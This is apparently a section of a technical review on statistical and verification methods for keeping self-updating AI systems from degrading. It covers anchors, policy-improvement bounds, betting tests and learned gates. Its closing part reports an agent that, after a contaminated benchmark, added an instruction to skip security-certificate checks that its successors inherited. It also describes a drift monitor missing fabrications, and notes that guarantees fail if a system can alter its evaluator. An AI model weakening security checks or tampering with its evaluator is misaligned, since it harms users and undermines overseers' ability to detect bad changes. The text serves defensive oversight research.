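- Losses too small to notice add up. Hamm and Zhang (2026), in *TAME*, simulated systems that rejected any edit with a measured drop of more than 0.05 in any skill. Over a run, one skill still fell by 0.50.
- The guarantee holds for one quantity while another gets worse. In one of Hamm and Zhang's language-model runs, a single edit to the prompt raised the average score on six kinds of task from 0.39 to 0.61, but the score on geometry fell from 0.29 to 0.08.

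A developer watching a single score would miss both the gradual losses and the fall in geometry. In the language-model runs, the edits changed a text prompt, not the weights, so a bound on the effects of weight changes could not have covered them. The checks in this section test the updated system, so many of them work for both prompt and weight changes.

### How small risks and small losses add up

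If each update independently has a 0.1% chance of being bad, the chance of at least one bad update in 1,000 is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. To keep that chance at 5%, the risk per update would have to be about 0.005%. Without independence, the only general upper limit is the sum of the individual risks, which is 100% for 1,000 updates at 0.1% each.

Small losses can also add up to a large one. Suppose a system has two skills with scores of 0.80 and 0.02, and each edit lowers the first by 0.05 and raises the second by 0.07. The average rises by 0.01 with each edit. After 14 edits, it has risen from 0.41 to 0.55, but the first skill has dropped to 0.10.

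Hamm and Zhang prove that this can happen under any rule that compares each new version only with the previous one. They propose comparing every skill with a fixed anchor, either its starting score or the best score it has reached. If the tolerance is 0.05 and every estimate is accurate to within 0.02, no skill can end more than 0.09 below its anchor, however many edits the system accepts. In the example, using the starting score as the anchor would block the second edit. Certified regions of weights have the same advantage, because they limit the total distance from one checked model instead of the length of each step.

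To test the anchors, Hamm and Zhang had a 4-billion-parameter model rewrite its own prompt over 50 decisions. Without an anchor, at least one skill fell more than 0.2 below its starting score in 13 of 30 runs. With either anchor, this happened in none of 30 runs. None of the 13 losses was still visible in the final prompt, so a test at the end would have missed them, but users would have encountered the worse versions along the way.

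Comparing with the previous version also prevented such losses in 15 runs, but those runs accepted only about four edits each, too few for losses to build up. In longer simulations where the skills conflicted strongly, 20–58% of runs using that rule lost a skill, compared with under 1% of runs using fixed anchors. Anchors also slow improvement. In the language-model test, the average score rose by 0.44 when the system kept any edit that raised it. The gain was 0.06 smaller with the starting anchor and 0.10 smaller with the best-score anchor.

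### Backtracking line search

If a developer can compute the loss exactly, the simplest check is to try the step and measure the new loss. Backtracking line search does this. It accepts a gradient step only if the loss falls by at least cη‖∇f(w)‖², where η is the learning rate and c is a small number such as 0.1. Otherwise it halves η and tries again. This is a stricter version of the method that Galli and colleagues tested in *Flatland*.

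The rule works on |x|, which isn't L-smooth. The search would reject the earlier step from 0.1 to −0.2, which doubled the loss. Halving the learning rate to 0.15 leads to −0.05, where the loss is 0.05, and the search accepts this step because the loss is below the required 0.085. If the loss has a nonzero gradient at the starting point and c is below 1, enough halvings will produce an acceptable step.

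The guarantee holds only if both loss values are computed on the same data, so a search on a mini-batch guarantees a lower loss only on that batch. The guarantee also covers only the loss being measured. In the earlier two-weight fine-tuning model, every step would pass the test even though safety loss grows with the fourth power of time. A developer could also measure a safety score and reject any step that lowers the score, but the score usually comes from a sample of prompts, so a statistical test is needed to tell whether it fell.

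### High-confidence policy improvement

In reinforcement learning, even the reward is only an estimate. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, let the user set a minimum performance ρ and an error probability δ. Their algorithm then returns a policy worse than ρ with probability at most δ. It works in three steps:

1. Put a fifth of the recorded episodes in a training set and the rest in a test set.
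2. Use the training set to choose one candidate policy.
3. Use the test set once, to calculate a lower bound on the candidate's performance. Return the candidate if the bound is at least ρ, and otherwise return nothing.

The episodes come from older policies, so the algorithm multiplies each return, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, by an importance weight. This is the probability of the episode's actions under the new policy divided by their probability under the old one. A few weights can be huge, so the algorithm caps each weighted return at a value c. Capping can only lower the average, which keeps the bound valid. With n test episodes, the bound is

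average − 7c·ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1)) − s·√(2·ln(2/δ)/n)

where s is the standard deviation of the capped values. If the average is 0.60, s is 0.5, c is 5 and δ is 5%, the bound is 0.51 with 1,000 episodes and 0.58 with 10,000. With ρ at 0.55, the algorithm would reject the candidate in the first case and accept it in the second.

None of this requires a smooth policy, but it does require the future to resemble the past. Thomas and colleagues warn that the guarantee is only approximate if the environment changes. Old data also becomes less useful for long responses. If the new policy is 1% more likely than the old one to pick each of a response's 1,000 tokens, that response's importance weight is about 21,000. A language-model developer would usually do better to sample new responses from the updated model in a test environment.

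The method needs a lot of data, but methods that rely on proofs to predict improvement can need more. Thomas and colleagues also tried conservative policy iteration, which Kakade and Langford introduced in 2002, on a small grid world. It needed more episodes than their plots covered before it could change the policy even once.

The user can set ρ to the performance of a trusted baseline, such as the policy already in use. Keeping the same baseline through many updates stops small losses from adding up, but the risk of a mistaken acceptance still grows. The 2015 paper put that risk at no more than 2δ over any number of updates. *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected the bound to kδ for k updates, which reaches 100% after 20 updates at δ = 5%.

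### Reused tests and rollback

Many developers simply score each new version on held-out examples, keep it if the score rises, and otherwise roll back to the previous one. Rolling back restores the earlier weights or prompt, but it can't undo anything the rejected version did while in use.

Scores become unreliable when the same examples are used to choose many updates. The highest score is often partly due to luck, and repeated selection favours versions that were lucky on that test set. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, let language models rewrite their own instructions and keep the rewrites that scored best. The final score overstated accuracy on separate data by 13 to 20 points with 16 test items, and by 1 to 5 points with 256. Scoring the first and current versions on 64 unused items removed the bias on average, although single estimates were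 still off by about 6 points.

Hamm and Zhang show how a developer can reuse a test set more safely. The part of the system that proposes edits must receive only a pass or fail result for each edit, not the test items or scores. Suppose a developer tests six skills over 100 decisions and wants 95% confidence overall that every estimate is within 0.05 of the truth. By Hamm and Zhang's formula, the developer would need about 216,000 items per skill if each decision used fresh items, but only about 6,800 if the developer reused one hidden set and replaced it after five accepted edits.

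Both figures are worst-case requirements. In Hamm and Zhang's simulations, none of the more than 600,000 edits accepted when the system met the theorem's conditions lowered the true average. But with only 100 items per skill, those conditions were so strict that the system accepted only one edit across 18,000 runs.

### Tests designed for many updates

*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) replaces "keep it if the score went up" with a betting test. The old and new versions answer the same questions, and the test ignores any question that both get right or both get wrong. It starts with a wealth of 1 and bets half its current wealth on the new version each time the two differ. A win multiplies the wealth by 1.5, and a loss multiplies it by 0.5. The system adopts the new version if the wealth reaches 20, which takes eight wins with no losses or ten wins with one loss.

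If the new version is no better, these bets don't make money on average, and the wealth has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The developer can therefore check after every question and stop as soon as the result is clear. In experiments with small Qwen models, 30–42% of the changes that keep-if-better accepted brought no real gain, while PACE accepted only the one real improvement in each run.

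The 5% limit applies to each decision, so 100 useless proposals could lead to five mistaken acceptances on average. Hu and Tang note that picking the best of several candidates before the test, or reusing the test's questions, invalidates the limit. In their larger study, none of the stricter rules they tried beat keep-if-better over whole runs. They also failed to reproduce the decline that ZayxShawn saw when no real improvement was available.

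*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) limits the risk over the whole series of tests by dividing one error budget among them. For example, it can allow test number k an error probability of 0.05/(k(k + 1)). These allowances add up to at most 5%, so the chance of ever accepting a change that doesn't improve the system is also at most 5%. Each test needs fresh samples, and the system must not be able to alter the evaluator.

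Later tests have to be much stricter. In one synthetic setting, the chance of accepting a real gain was 28.7% at an error level of 5%, but only 4.6% at the level left for the tenth test. The extra evaluation can also take a lot of computation. Wu and colleagues simulated a system that tuned a numerical method. A quick screening test let through at least one useless or harmful change in 76.5% of runs. The full procedure let through none, but used 8.9 times as many evaluations. Testing every change at the 5% level did just as well with slightly fewer evaluations.

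They also tried the procedure on real weight updates to an image classifier. It accepted a first round of further training, which raised accuracy by 11.9 points on 25,000 test draws. It rejected a second round, which had gained 0.4 points on the development images but nothing on the test draws. So the procedure can be run on a trained network, though two decisions are far too few to measure its error rate.

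### A limit on learned gates

Running a full test on every update is slow, so a developer might train a classifier to recognize unsafe updates. Scrivens proves that such a classifier faces a trade-off between blocking unsafe updates and accepting safe ones.

Suppose the gate sees a few features of each update. For both safe and unsafe updates these follow normal distributions with the same spread, and the two means are Δ standard deviations apart. If the gate may accept a share δ of unsafe updates, the largest share of safe ones it can accept is

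Φ(Φ⁻¹(δ) + Δ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Scrivens considers a million updates and a total risk of 1, the sum of δ over all of them. The best choice is then δ = one in a million, which puts the cutoff 4.75 standard deviations above the unsafe mean. With Δ = 1, a safe update has to land 3.75 standard deviations above its own mean to pass. Only about 87 in a million do.

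Scrivens compares this with 500,000 for the Lipschitz-ball verifier, assuming that it accepts half of the safe updates and no unsafe ones. The formula shows how much the comparison depends on Δ:

| Separation Δ | Safe updates accepted, out of a million |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 87 |
| 2 | 2,900 |
| 3 | 40,000 |
| 5 | 597,000 |

With well-chosen features, a learned gate could therefore outperform the assumed verifier. But Scrivens measured separations of only 0.06 to 0.09 on three simulated robots. On a small controller, all 18 learned gates failed. One accepted 37% of unsafe updates on average, and another, retrained every 50 steps, rejected every update after step 42.

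The theorem also assumes that wherever the features of safe updates fall, those of some unsafe updates fall too. The limit doesn't apply to the ball verifier because a valid ball contains no unsafe models, so there is no such overlap inside it. A learned gate could use the same region if it were given an update's distance from the checked model. The theorem is therefore better evidence that good information matters than that learning and proof differ fundamentally.

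The verifier's advantage also depends on having a valid Lipschitz constant, which nobody has established for a large language model, and on useful updates falling inside the ball. On Scrivens's small controller, the usual random changes had a typical length of 0.155 and the ball had a radius of 0.0073, so the verifier would have rejected practically all of them. It accepted all 500 updates in its test because Scrivens made the changes 30 times smaller.

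The number of accepted updates is also a poor measure of progress. In another test, Scrivens used gradients to improve the controller inside one ball, and performance had risen by 2.95% by the time the controller had used 95% of the radius. Going beyond the ball requires a new check. For a language model, that check would be a test on a sample of prompts, with its own chance of error.

### The cost of much smaller steps

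A developer could shrink every update until a proof covers it. If each step is 30 times shorter, covering the same distance takes 30 times as many updates in a straight line, and about 900 times as many if the steps go in random directions. In ordinary training, the image classifier discussed earlier would have needed about 50 times more steps to stay below the stability limit.

Lowering the learning rate may not make training as safe as expected either. After a moderate cut, sharpness can rise to the new limit, although a large enough cut can keep it below the limit throughout training. Smaller steps also don't prevent gradual drift if the developer compensates with more steps. In the fourth-power model, the safety loss depends on the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps, so taking ten times as many steps at a tenth of the rate does the same damage.

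Smaller steps also need more examples to test statistically. For one standard test, Wu and colleagues give a sample size that grows with 1/μ², where μ is the true gain. With a 5% error level and an 80% chance of accepting the update, a gain of 2 points needs about 45,000 paired examples. Splitting that update into ten steps of 0.2 points would require 4.5 million examples for each step, or 1,000 times as many in total. A test that accounts for how few answers change at each step would need fewer, but testing every step would still take more examples than testing once at the end.

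A developer can instead take many small steps and test only the final model. The combined change is then large enough to measure, but any harm along the way goes unnoticed until the test.

### Monitoring systems that modify themselves

Several proposals apply these ideas to AI agents that change their own prompts, tools or code. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) requires fresh, independent runs of the old and new agents before a change, and keeps the old agent if the evidence is insufficient. According to Hamm and Zhang, its rule for protecting solved tasks compares each new agent only with the current one, so losses could still add up. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) uses a shrinking error budget and corrects for how each change alters the agent's working conditions. Wu and colleagues note that this combination has not been proved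 safe.

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) monitor drift directly in *SAHOO*, using a Goal Drift Index that combines changes in meaning, vocabulary, structure and the overall distribution of outputs. The system stops if the index passes a threshold, if the risk of losing earlier gains becomes too high, or if an answer breaks every constraint. In tests of an 8-billion-parameter model on 189 coding, mathematics and truthfulness tasks, scores rose by 18.3% on code and 16.8% on mathematics, with no broken constraints.

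On the truthfulness tasks, scores rose by only 3.8% and the system committed 170 violations, more than half of them fabrications. Average drift on these tasks was 0.35, well below the threshold of 0.44, so the index was a poor warning of the failures that mattered most. The evidence is also hard to interpret because the paper reports two different shares of tasks that converged, 27.5% and 91.5%.

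Monitoring is harder when a system can pass a bad change on to its successors. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Roesner and Kohno in which a contaminated benchmark led an agent to add an instruction to skip security-certificate checks. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for unrelated tasks, even after further improvement on a clean benchmark. To repair such a system by rollback, a developer would have to find the version that introduced the instruction and return to an earlier one.

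Better tests can catch more of these changes. Pu and colleagues report that specially selected test suites for a coding agent rejected 59.9% of revisions that changed its behaviour, compared with 25.3% for the project's existing tests. The selected suites also wrongly rejected 4% of the harmless revisions.
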